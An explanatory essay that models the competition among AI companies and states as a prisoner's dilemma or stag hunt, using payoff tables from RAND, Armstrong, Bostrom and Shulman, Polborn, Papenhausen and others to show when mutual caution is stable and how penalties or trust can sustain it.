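# The AI race as a prisoner's dilemma: why mutual caution is unstable and how penalties for defection can stabilise it

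## The players, their choices and the game theory needed

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to be the first to build very capable artificial intelligence. Taking care slows a developer down, because testing one model uses staff, computers and time that could go into building the next. People often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each competitor does better by hurrying, whatever the others do, yet all of them end up worse off than if everyone had taken care.

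If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, competitors will not keep promises of caution unless they expect a penalty for breaking them, such as a fine or retaliation by rivals. But the race may instead resemble a stag hunt, in which everyone is content to be careful as long as everyone else is. Caution can then last without penalties, but only if competitors trust one another enough. Telling the two games apart takes a little game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

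### Who is racing

The leading companies include Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They decide directly when to train a model, how long to test it and when to release it. The states that matter most are the United States and China. Governments mostly act indirectly, through export controls, investment restrictions, industrial policy and regulation.

In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the race as a game between two countries. They assumed that governments guide their companies and can always speed up development by moving resources away from managing risk. That is a strong assumption for the United States, where companies still make many of these decisions themselves, and they acknowledge that there are several overlapping races among states, firms and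 researchers. The logic of the game is much the same whoever plays it, except that a government can fine a company, while no higher authority can fine two governments.

The prize in the RAND study is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Whoever gets there first could gain new markets, diplomatic and military advantage, and influence over technical standards. A developer that hurries keeps most of what it gains but shares the risks of haste with everybody else. Those risks include terrorists using AI to make weapons, systems that escape their developers' control, and a crisis between great powers.

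The players are also close together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). With leads this short, a developer that slows down to take care may be overtaken, a risk it would not face with a ten-year lead.

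### What safe play and racing look like

Playing safe means developing AI at a pace that leaves time for precautions, while racing means developing it as fast as possible at the expense of precautions. Abraham and colleagues call these choices "baseline" and "accelerated". In practice, a safe developer might test a model for months, limit the training of stronger ones, and hold a finished model back if the tests go badly, while a racing developer does none of this.

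Anthropic gave an example of safe play on 30 November 2026, when it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It said it would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by then. It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). According to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), more than 100 employees are moving out of the teams that build models, joining dozens who had already moved to security, monitoring and alignment (making a model's behaviour fit its users' intentions and human values). The company will test a 14-day wait before a significantly stronger model may help to build the next one. Amodei would like lawmakers to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

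Developers can play safe in this sense without halting development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down, defines pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators to confirm it, while training and technical progress continue.

The two choices are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. A developer is racing if it gives up precautions to go faster, so long hours alone don't count as racing. Abraham and colleagues mention that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks. This is decent evidence of competitive pressure, but people can spend a 60-hour week on safety tests. A company can also look both careful and fast. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and some of them argue that it has pushed the whole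 industry closer to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes part of this, writing that a company in the lead is better able to pull others towards better practice, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

A game with only two choices leaves out all of this detail. The simplification seems justified because it makes the incentives clear, but the game would be a poor way to decide which label a particular company deserves.

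### The prisoner's dilemma

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, tested whether people would settle on the outcome game theory predicted. They persuaded two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, to play a small game a hundred times in a row. The theory implied that both should act selfishly in every round, but both often cooperated. *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958) reported six experiments and analyses along these lines and suggested changes that would bring the theory closer to how people play and bargain.

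John Nash, after whom the Nash equilibrium is named, sent Flood and Dresher comments on a draft. He pointed out that the players' cooperation over a hundred rounds did not show that selfish play would be irrational in a single round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts this exchange and corrects folklore about the game's origins. The mathematician Albert Tucker invented the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Many accounts, including the RAND study, also credit him with the name, but its earliest known use in print is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

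In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and have enough evidence to convict both on only a minor charge. They make each suspect the same offer. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years. Each must choose without knowing what the other has chosen.

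A player's *best reply* is the choice that gives it the best outcome, given what the other player chooses. If the other prisoner stays silent, a prisoner goes free by testifying and serves one year by staying silent, so the best reply is to testify. If the other prisoner testifies, testifying brings two years and silence brings three, so the best reply is again to testify. A choice that is best for a player whatever the others do is a *dominant strategy*. Testifying is the dominant strategy for both prisoners, so both testify and serve two years each, although they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent.

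A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual testimony is an equilibrium, since a prisoner who switched to silence alone would serve an extra year, but mutual silence is not, since either prisoner could walk free by testifying. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome for the players, and here both prisoners would be better off if they switched to silence together.

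Game theorists give the four possible payoffs standard letters. With the choices of the AI race in place of the prisoners', the payoffs to one player are:

| | The rival plays safe | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The player plays safe** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **The player races** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

- Prisoner's dilemma: T > R > P > S
- Stag hunt: R > T ≥ P > S

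Higher payoffs are better, so for a prisoner T is going free and S is the three-year sentence. P, the "punishment" payoff, is what each player gets when both race. The name can mislead, because nobody imposes it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best reply both to a rival who plays safe, because T exceeds R, and to a rival who races, because P exceeds S. But R exceeds P, so both players do worse when they both race than when they both play safe. A player *defects* by racing while the others play safe, or after agreeing with them to play safe.

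For the argument to hold, each player needs to know only its own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and doesn't need to predict what the other will do. A prisoner would testify even if certain that the partner would stay silent.

### The stag hunt

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can bring down a stag only if they work together, but either can leave at any moment and catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, hunting stag together is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. So R is 4, T and P are both 3, and S is 0.

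T and P need not be equal in a stag hunt. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2004) observes that hunting hare may yield slightly more when the other hunter is after the stag, because there is less competition for hares. If the difference is small, the game is still a stag hunt. Some definitions also let P exceed T, but that fits the AI race badly, because a developer has a better chance of winning against a cautious rival than against one that is also racing.

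Neither hunter has a dominant strategy, because each does best by matching the other's choice. Hunting stag earns 4 instead of 3 if the partner hunts stag, and hunting hare earns 3 instead of 0 if the partner hunts hare. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the first.

The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the order of R and T, which determines whether a player facing a careful rival would rather be careful too or take advantage of it. Abraham and colleagues derive both games from one model of the AI race. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when the gain from racing outweighs the shared danger, and what the researchers call a coordination game, which has the structure of a stag hunt, when the danger outweighs the gain.

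### Two meanings of "unstable"

People who call mutual caution in AI unstable can mean two quite different things, and they often run them together.

In a prisoner's dilemma, mutual caution is not an equilibrium. Even if two developers are both cautious and each is sure the other will stay that way, each gains by defecting. Trust does not help, and if anything it makes defection more comfortable, since a developer can safely beat a rival it trusts to stay cautious. For this reason, economists such as Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore object to treating the prisoner's dilemma as the standard model of cooperation. They argue that if cooperation is not an equilibrium, the problem has no solution. That seems right for a single, simultaneous game. Making cooperation stable requires changing the game, by altering the payoffs or by letting the players meet again.

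In a stag hunt, mutual caution is an equilibrium, but doubt can destroy it. Let *m* be a hunter's trust, meaning the probability they assign to their partner staying with the stag. Waiting for the stag is then worth 4*m* on average, while the hare is always worth 3, so the stag is the better bet only if *m* is above three quarters. A hunter who is 70 per cent sure of the partner expects 2.8 from the stag and goes after the hare. Two such hunters will both go home with hares, although both wanted the stag and neither meant to cheat. In AI, a rumour of a secret training run might create the same kind of doubt. In every version of the game that Abraham and colleagues analysed, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

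These failures look alike from the outside because everybody ends up racing in both games. The difference is that a developer certain that its rivals would play safe would still race in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a stag hunt.

A penalty for racing therefore serves a different purpose in each game. In a prisoner's dilemma, it has to outweigh the gain from defecting against a cautious rival, T − R. A prisoner who testifies against a silent partner saves one year in prison. If testifying also brings a penalty as bad as six months in prison, the prisoner still testifies. Once the penalty is worse than a year, silence becomes the best reply to silence, and mutual silence becomes an equilibrium.

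In a stag hunt, R is already larger than T, so a penalty has no such gain to cancel, but it can reduce the amount of trust that caution requires. If any hunter who takes a hare faces a penalty of 1, the hare is worth only 2, and the stag becomes the better bet once *m* passes one half. The hunter who was 70 per cent sure now stays. With a penalty above 3, the stag is the better choice even for a hunter with no trust. Small penalties can therefore be useful here in a way that they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Each hunter also has more reason to trust the partner, who faces the same penalty.

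The same contrast applies to verification, the means by which players check that others are playing safe. Hunters in a stag hunt might need no penalty if they could watch each other, but a prisoner who could see that the partner was staying silent would still testify.

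## Why mutual caution fails when the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The payoffs in the AI race depend on how much coming first is worth, how much speed improves the odds of coming first, and how much danger rushing adds. Abraham and colleagues include these factors in a two-country model simple enough to work through by hand.

### Building the payoff table

Each country chooses once between safe play and racing, without knowing what the other has chosen. Exactly one of them then reaches AGI first. Four quantities determine how well each country does:

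- *A* is the payoff of reaching AGI first. It includes the benefits of using the technology as well as those of developing it.
- *B* is the payoff of coming second. It is lower than *A* but still positive, because the second country can adopt what the first has built.
- *x* is the chance that a safe player beats a racing one. It is below one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first.
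- *c* is the shared harm, the expected cost of catastrophe that falls on each player if at least one of them races.

A player's expected payoff is *A* times its chance of coming first, plus *B* times its chance of coming second, minus *c* if anybody races. A country that races against a safe rival comes first with probability 1 − *x*, for example, so it expects (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. The payoffs to one player are:

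| | The rival plays safe | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The player plays safe** | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **The player races** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 10. These numbers are arbitrary, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured the real values. A shared harm of 10 could represent a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000.

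If both countries play safe, each expects half of 100 plus half of 20, which is 60. If one races alone, it has a 70 per cent chance of coming first and expects 70 + 6 − 10 = 66, while its safe rival expects 30 + 14 − 10 = 34. If both race, their odds are even again but both face the danger, so each expects 60 − 10 = 50. With the player's payoff first and the rival's second, the table becomes:

| | The rival plays safe | The rival races |
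|---|---|---|
| **The player plays safe** | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| **The player races** | 66, 34 | 50, 50 |

### Why both players race

A player that expects its rival to play safe will race, because the left-hand column gives it 66 for racing and 60 for playing safe. If it expects its rival to race, it will still race, because it gets 50 for racing and 34 for playing safe. The rival has the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both race and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had played safe.

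The racing gain, *g*, explains both comparisons. Against a safe rival, racing raises a player's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. First place is worth 80 more than second, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 16. In general, *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). But racing also creates a danger that lowers the player's payoff by 10, so the player is only 6 better off.

If the rival races, racing too raises the player's chance of coming first from 30 to 50 per cent, which is again worth 16. Nothing is subtracted this time, because the rival has already created the danger and the player will suffer from it either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) relies on the same cancellation in its model of the AGI race, where the shared catastrophe does not affect each side's decision about whether to move first.

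In standard notation, a prisoner's dilemma requires T > R > P > S. In this model, T > R when *g* > *c*, R > P when *c* > 0, and P > S when *g* > 0. The last two conditions always hold, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma exactly when *g* > *c*. (The prose of the RAND appendix mixes up the labels of these inequalities, but its final condition is correct.) With *g* at 16, any shared harm below 16 produces the dilemma. If *c* is larger than *g*, the race becomes a stag hunt.

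Promises don't change this, even if each government believes the other, because each can still gain 6 by breaking its word. If both do, neither improves its odds of winning, and both take on a danger worth 10.

Mutual caution fails if *g* exceeds *c* for just one player, so it can fail even when the two sides disagree about the danger. Suppose one country puts the shared harm at 20 and the other at 10. The more worried country would play safe against a safe rival, because it expects 60 from playing safe and 56 from racing. But if it knows that its rival will race regardless, it expects 24 from playing safe and 40 from racing, so it races too.

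Abraham and colleagues simplify their model by assuming that one racer creates as much danger as two, and acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the risk. Suppose the harm to each player were 10 with one racer and 30 with two. Two racers would then expect a payoff of 30 each, and a player facing a racer would do slightly better by staying safe, for a payoff of 34. Each country would want to race only if the other did not, a game known as chicken. Mutual caution would still fail, because a lone racer would still get 66, but one of the two might back down.

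### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that both players race depends on five premises:

- Being first is worth much more than being second.
- Caution costs speed.
- The players cannot bind themselves in advance.
- A racer bears only part of the harm it causes.
- The players choose only once.

If the players could bind themselves, both would do it, since each prefers 60 to 50. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with two chief executives who seem to be in this position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Players in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather everyone paused than everyone raced, so we can't tell from these answers which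 game the companies are playing. That depends on whether they would keep to a pause.

The running example fits the premise about harm. A lone racer does 10 of harm to itself and another 10 to its rival. If it had to bear all 20, the harm would outweigh the 16 it gains from racing, and it would stay safe. The table understates the total harm because it leaves out people outside the two countries, whom a catastrophe would also harm.

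The least realistic premise is that the players choose only once, since developers decide again with every model they train. If the players meet repeatedly, each can punish the other for racing, and caution may survive. But being able to choose again does not by itself remove the temptation to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep advancing until they choose to stop. As long as the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm prefers to continue whatever its rival does.

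The first two premises are claims about technology and markets, and there are reasonable objections to both.

### Is coming first worth so much?

A late developer can copy what worked and avoid what failed. Abraham and colleagues accept that a large second-mover advantage would change the game, and Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show how it might. In their model, two firms can each release an AI system immediately or test it for a period first. Releasing early gains a firm a larger share of the market, but waiting lets it see whether its rival's system was safe. Because developers use similar methods, it also learns something about the safety of its own system.

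The result depends on how likely the systems are to be unsafe. If the chance is fairly low, both firms may release too early, in a race to the bottom. At a higher risk the problem reverses, and each firm holds back, hoping the other will do the experimenting. Once the risk is high enough, neither releases early, whether they compete or coordinate.

So competition doesn't always lead firms to rush. In this model, firms can withdraw an unsafe system after a period, and a firm that waited can learn from the failure. But waiting seems to help least when the danger is greatest, because a firm can't learn much from a catastrophe that destroys both it and its rival. The model also concerns the release of a system, while the RAND model concerns its development. A company can let a competitor release first while it goes on training its own next system.

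Choi and colleagues also give three reasons to expect an advantage from being first. Users' questions and corrections provide data that improve a model, which attracts more users. Customers who have built their work around one system find it hard to switch. A developer with better internal models can use them to program the next generation faster. The last reason probably matters most for a race to AGI, because it turns a small lead into a larger one even without customers.

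In a race between states, the gap could be wider still. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the winner gains decisive military, geopolitical and economic dominance and that the loser effectively loses its sovereignty. This is a guess about what AGI would do, but a government may act on it, and the game depends on what the players believe their payoffs are.

In the running example, *g* falls to 10 when *B* rises to 50 and the other numbers stay the same. A player would therefore be tempted to race against a safe rival until the second-mover advantage made second place worth half as much as first place.

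### Does caution cost speed?

Customers don't want a product that makes things up or leaks their data, so a developer might win by being careful. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of liability insurance for AI companies, fierce competition should lead firms to invest a good deal in preventing many types of accident. Much of this work is hard to distinguish from improving the product.

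For the same reason, though, customer demand for safety does little to weaken the dilemma. Even a racing developer will fix the faults that drive customers away. It will mostly give up precautions that customers can't see and wouldn't pay for, such as long tests for whether a model could help to build a weapon. The same analysis concludes that companies neglect research into rare catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

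Abraham and colleagues suggest that hurried development could also backfire by causing minor accidents, and that the public backlash could stall progress and shrink the advantage of being first. If the backlash fell only on the racer, the safe rival's chance of winning, *x*, would rise. In the running example, a rise from 0.3 to 0.375 would be enough to lower *g* to 10 and remove the temptation to race.

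This objection is strong if the public and regulators can tell who was careless, but they may well blame the whole industry. A general clampdown would slow both the safe developer and the racer, leaving *x* about the same. Accidents also have to happen early enough to affect the race, and a developer a few months from its goal might reasonably bet that they won't.

### Rivalry, numbers and knowledge

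Developers can take some precautions without taking all of them. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) treated caution as a matter of degree and asked how far competition would reduce it.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level *q*, a random number between 0 and µ. (The original paper uses *c* for skill, but here *c* already stands for the shared harm.) Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *q* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

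A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when *e* is 1. µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in skill.

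Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled anyone is, including themselves, and that all teams choose the same *s*. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of seeing a rival win is worth *se*, so the cut brings a gain of ε*se*/µ. But the cut also makes the team's own AI more likely to cause a disaster. That matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

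*s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if µ is at least *en*.

With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team expects a payoff of 0.25 but would expect 0.5 if both took full precautions, which is the same trap as in the RAND table. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. More competitors make the race more dangerous here because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while cutting safety improves its odds of winning by as much as before.

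Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own skill, and when every team knows everybody's. With µ at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knows any team's skill** | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| **Each team knows its own** | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
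| **Every team knows all** | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between two ignorant teams removes the risk, because neither gains enough from beating the other to justify the danger. Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every other case.

If every team knows the others' skill, the most skilled team always wins, but its lead over the second team, Δ, limits how much safety it can choose. To overtake, the second team would have to choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's, and it stops being willing to do so once the leader's safety is down to Δ/*e*. When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can therefore take only a tenth of full precautions, and the risk of disaster is 90 per cent. A close race is thus dangerous when every team knows it is close, which is worrying if Amodei is right that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

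When teams know only their own skill, the weak ones take the most risk, because they have no chance of winning otherwise. Adding teams can then lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it. If µ is 5, so that skill matters far more than corner-cutting, and *e* is 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five. With more teams, it is less likely that all of them are weak, and so less likely that a reckless one wins.

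The models also differ on how the number of competitors affects recklessness. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that recklessness is worst with two competitors and falls as others join, provided that the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who can cause the catastrophe. In *Racing to the precipice*, only the winner can, so a team with many rivals can largely ignore the risk it creates. Polborn assumes that every developer ends up with a working product and that the least restrained one determines the danger for all. A developer that loosens its restrictions then bears the extra risk whether or not it wins. With more competitors, a slight loosening is also less likely to decide the winner.

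Polborn's assumption seems closer to the present, when several companies have powerful models at once and any of them could cause serious harm. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption fits better if the first AGI quickly makes all others irrelevant. Anyone who argues for fewer or more AI companies is implicitly choosing between these assumptions.

Polborn also shows that a catastrophe much worse than losing the race may not deter recklessness. If a small technical advantage is very likely to decide the contest, all players drop their restrictions completely, even when the prize is trivial compared with the potential loss. In the RAND model, a player has to accept all of *c* to gain *g*. When caution comes in degrees, a player can instead accept a little more risk for much better odds of winning, and its rivals can then do the same.

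### Racing for a prize not worth winning

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a limited budget, which each firm divides between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes AGI less likely to bring doom but delays its arrival.

In this model, unlike Polborn's earlier one, having more firms increases the danger. If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

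A firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only while the number of firms in the race is below a critical point. Once there are more firms than that, reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that gets there, because the risk of doom outweighs the prize, but the firms still race.

A firm that drops out of the race is still in danger, because its rivals carry on and it will suffer with everyone else if they cause a catastrophe. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

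The RAND table can produce the same result. Raise the shared harm in the running example from 10 to 70, and two racing players expect −10 each. Both would be better off if AGI were never built and they got nothing. But a player that switches to safe play while its rival races expects 44 − 70 = −26, which is worse. Its chance of coming first has fallen from 50 to 30 per cent, and it still faces all of the danger. (With a harm this large, mutual caution is an equilibrium too, but that is no comfort to a player whose rival is already racing.)

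This may explain why some people who lead AI companies warn that the technology could be disastrous while spending billions to build it. Their warnings could be sincere, though critics often take the spending as proof that they aren't. A person who believed the warnings might still prefer to be in the race if it was going to happen anyway. Such a person would also have reason to ask for regulation, since rules that bind every firm remove the pressure to keep up.

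The critical point also matters for policies that restrict computing power or money. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of doom once AGI arrives reverses at the critical point. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend part of them on safety. Limiting resources could therefore do harm when there are few firms and good when there are many.

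The two models differ most in what a single careful firm can achieve. In the running example, a country that binds itself to safe play gets 34, because its rival's best reply is still to race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors may slow down too, and all of them may gain. Firms in their model can adjust their speed by degrees, and each has less reason to hurry when its rivals slow down. The commitment would not have this effect if the firm could quietly reverse it.

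## When the race is a stag hunt instead

If the shared harm in the running example is 20 instead of 10, the two countries no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. The racing gain is still 16, because the prize and the odds have not changed, but a country that races against a safe rival now does itself 20 of harm to get it. The payoffs become:

| | The rival plays safe | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
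| **The player plays safe** | 60, 60 | 24, 56 |
| **The player races** | 56, 24 | 40, 40 |

If its rival plays safe, a country gets 60 by playing safe too and 56 by racing, so mutual caution is a Nash equilibrium. If its rival races, it gets 40 by racing and 24 by playing safe, so mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium. Both countries prefer mutual caution, which makes the game a stag hunt. In Abraham and colleagues' model, this is always the case when *c* exceeds *g*.

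A small change in the risk of catastrophe can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If a harm of 10 represents a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, a harm of 20 represents a 2 per cent chance, and the game changes at 1.6 per cent. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so two well-informed people could agree about everything else and still disagree about which game the countries are playing.

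Everybody may end up racing in either game, so developers' speed doesn't show which game they are playing. Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, has long argued that AI is not clearly an arms race, and admits that this is hard to explain when the companies say they are racing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares making this argument to pointing at chess champions in the middle of their games and denying that this is a chess tournament. She argues that going fast may be a bad choice even for a selfish player, and that large numbers of people do sometimes make bad choices.

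### How likely must disaster be?

Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, worked out how probable a catastrophe has to be in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post responds partly to Hunter Ash, a sceptic of AI safety arguments, who had claimed that nuclear deterrence offers no model for restraint in AI. Ash argued that a country can build nuclear weapons without ever using them, but that building a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at almost everything) is the same act as using it. If a rival builds one first and keeps control of it, the loser cannot retaliate. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

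Papenhausen replies that building nuclear weapons and using them are two different games. Suppose an arsenal costs 1 and lets its owner take 2 from a rival that has none. A lone builder gains 1 and its rival loses 2, while two builders lose 1 each, so building is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons is a stag hunt if both sides can retaliate. Suppose both get 0 if neither strikes. If only one strikes, it loses 2 and its rival loses 5. If both strike, each loses only 4, because each may have destroyed some of the other's missiles. So each country does best to hold its fire if the other does, and to strike if the other strikes. Papenhausen thinks the AI race resembles this second game.

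In the AI version, each of two sides either builds superintelligence or does not. If neither builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone wins the race, and if both build, each has an even chance of winning. With probability *p* the winner loses control of its AI, and doom follows, which costs each side *D*. Otherwise the winner gains *W* and the loser loses the same amount. A side can therefore expect:

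- 0 if neither builds
- (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* if it builds alone
- −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* if only its rival builds
- −*pD* if both build, since its chances of gaining and losing *W* cancel out

When the rival abstains, building is better than abstaining only if (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pD*, which means *p* must be less than *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it.

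| How bad doom is, compared with how good winning is | Probability of doom above which the game is a stag hunt |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% |

Suppose *W* is 10 and *D* is 90. If the chance of doom is 5 per cent, a lone builder expects 9.5 − 4.5 = 5, which is better than nothing. If the chance is 20 per cent, it expects 8 − 18 = −10 and would rather abstain as long as its rival does. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is correct only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good. Papenhausen considers it fairly conservative to treat doom as nine times as bad as winning is good, because doom means that people permanently lose control of the future and probably die out.

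The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to a rival, because a side whose rival is not building cannot lose the race. People usually give the fear of losing as the reason for racing, but that fear matters only to a side that doubts its rival's restraint. It makes mutual caution harder to achieve in a stag hunt without turning the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Some of the people in charge seem to be above the threshold by their own estimates. Papenhausen notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 per cent or more. Hassabis has called it "probably non-negligible", while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero", which could be above or below the threshold.

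These estimates don't apply directly to the RAND model, though. Papenhausen's players decide whether to build at all, so *p* covers the whole danger of superintelligence. In the RAND model somebody always builds AGI, the players decide only how carefully, and *c* covers only the danger that haste adds. If a leader thinks a hurried project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster and a careful one 9 per cent, that leader has a strong reason to support a ban but hardly any reason to slow down without one.

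### How much is winning worth?

Since the threshold depends on the ratio of *D* to *W*, anyone who values winning highly enough can reject the conclusion. One commenter on Papenhausen's post argued that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, because the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own ends. If doom is only half as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 67 per cent.

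The commenter first set this aside, saying that real leaders don't calculate that way, but then thought of a more personal version. Getting superintelligence quickly could let a leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen replied that government leaders mostly don't consider life extension, though the heads of AI companies might. The commenter expected that to change, because anyone who takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear extinction will notice at about the same time that it could extend their life.

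This seems right, but it is a better argument for building superintelligence soon than for beating a rival to it. A leader who wants to live longer could benefit from another country's medicine. The argument is also weaker against a short pause than against a permanent one, and a payoff of 0 for not building implies a permanent pause.

The same commenter doubted that losing would be so bad, because a rival in control of its AI would probably not wipe out the losers and might share most of their values. Papenhausen agreed that this would change the game when the risk of doom is low. If the loser loses less than the winner gains, both sides may prefer both building to neither building, a game called deadlock. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing costs 2 and doom costs 90. If both build and avoid doom, each expects 4, so they prefer both building to both abstaining if the chance of doom is below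 about 4 per cent. Between 4 and 10 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10 per cent they are in a stag hunt, as before.

At the opposite extreme, winning might be worth nothing in itself. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence count against racing. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational and well informed, and care above all about their own survival. A state like that wants to win only so that nobody else can threaten it, and gains nothing by dominating a rival that is not building. In Papenhausen's formula, *W* is then 0, and any chance of doom makes the game a stag hunt.

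Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for its rival. (Read in the usual order, their printed table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but their explanation makes clear that it belongs to the racer.) Their conclusion depends heavily on what states want. They quote Amodei's hope, in a 2024 essay, that democracies will use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A government might want that purely for protection, but one that also valued superiority for its own sake would have a positive *W* and could again face a prisoner's dilemma.

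Others doubt that the winner would gain so much power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that a country might need to be many steps ahead of its rivals to dominate them. Such a lead would be hard to keep. Rivals could steal the leader's models, and they might sabotage or bomb its data centres if they saw they were about to fall hopelessly behind. In the RAND model, these obstacles narrow the gap between *A* and *B* and so reduce the racing gain.

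They sum up their case in three payoff tables. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, with 4 for a lone racer, 3 each for mutual restraint, 2 each for mutual racing and 0 for a player who holds back alone. The second lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1 to reflect the risks of racing. The third also lowers the lone racer's payoff to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, to reflect doubts about the military advantage.

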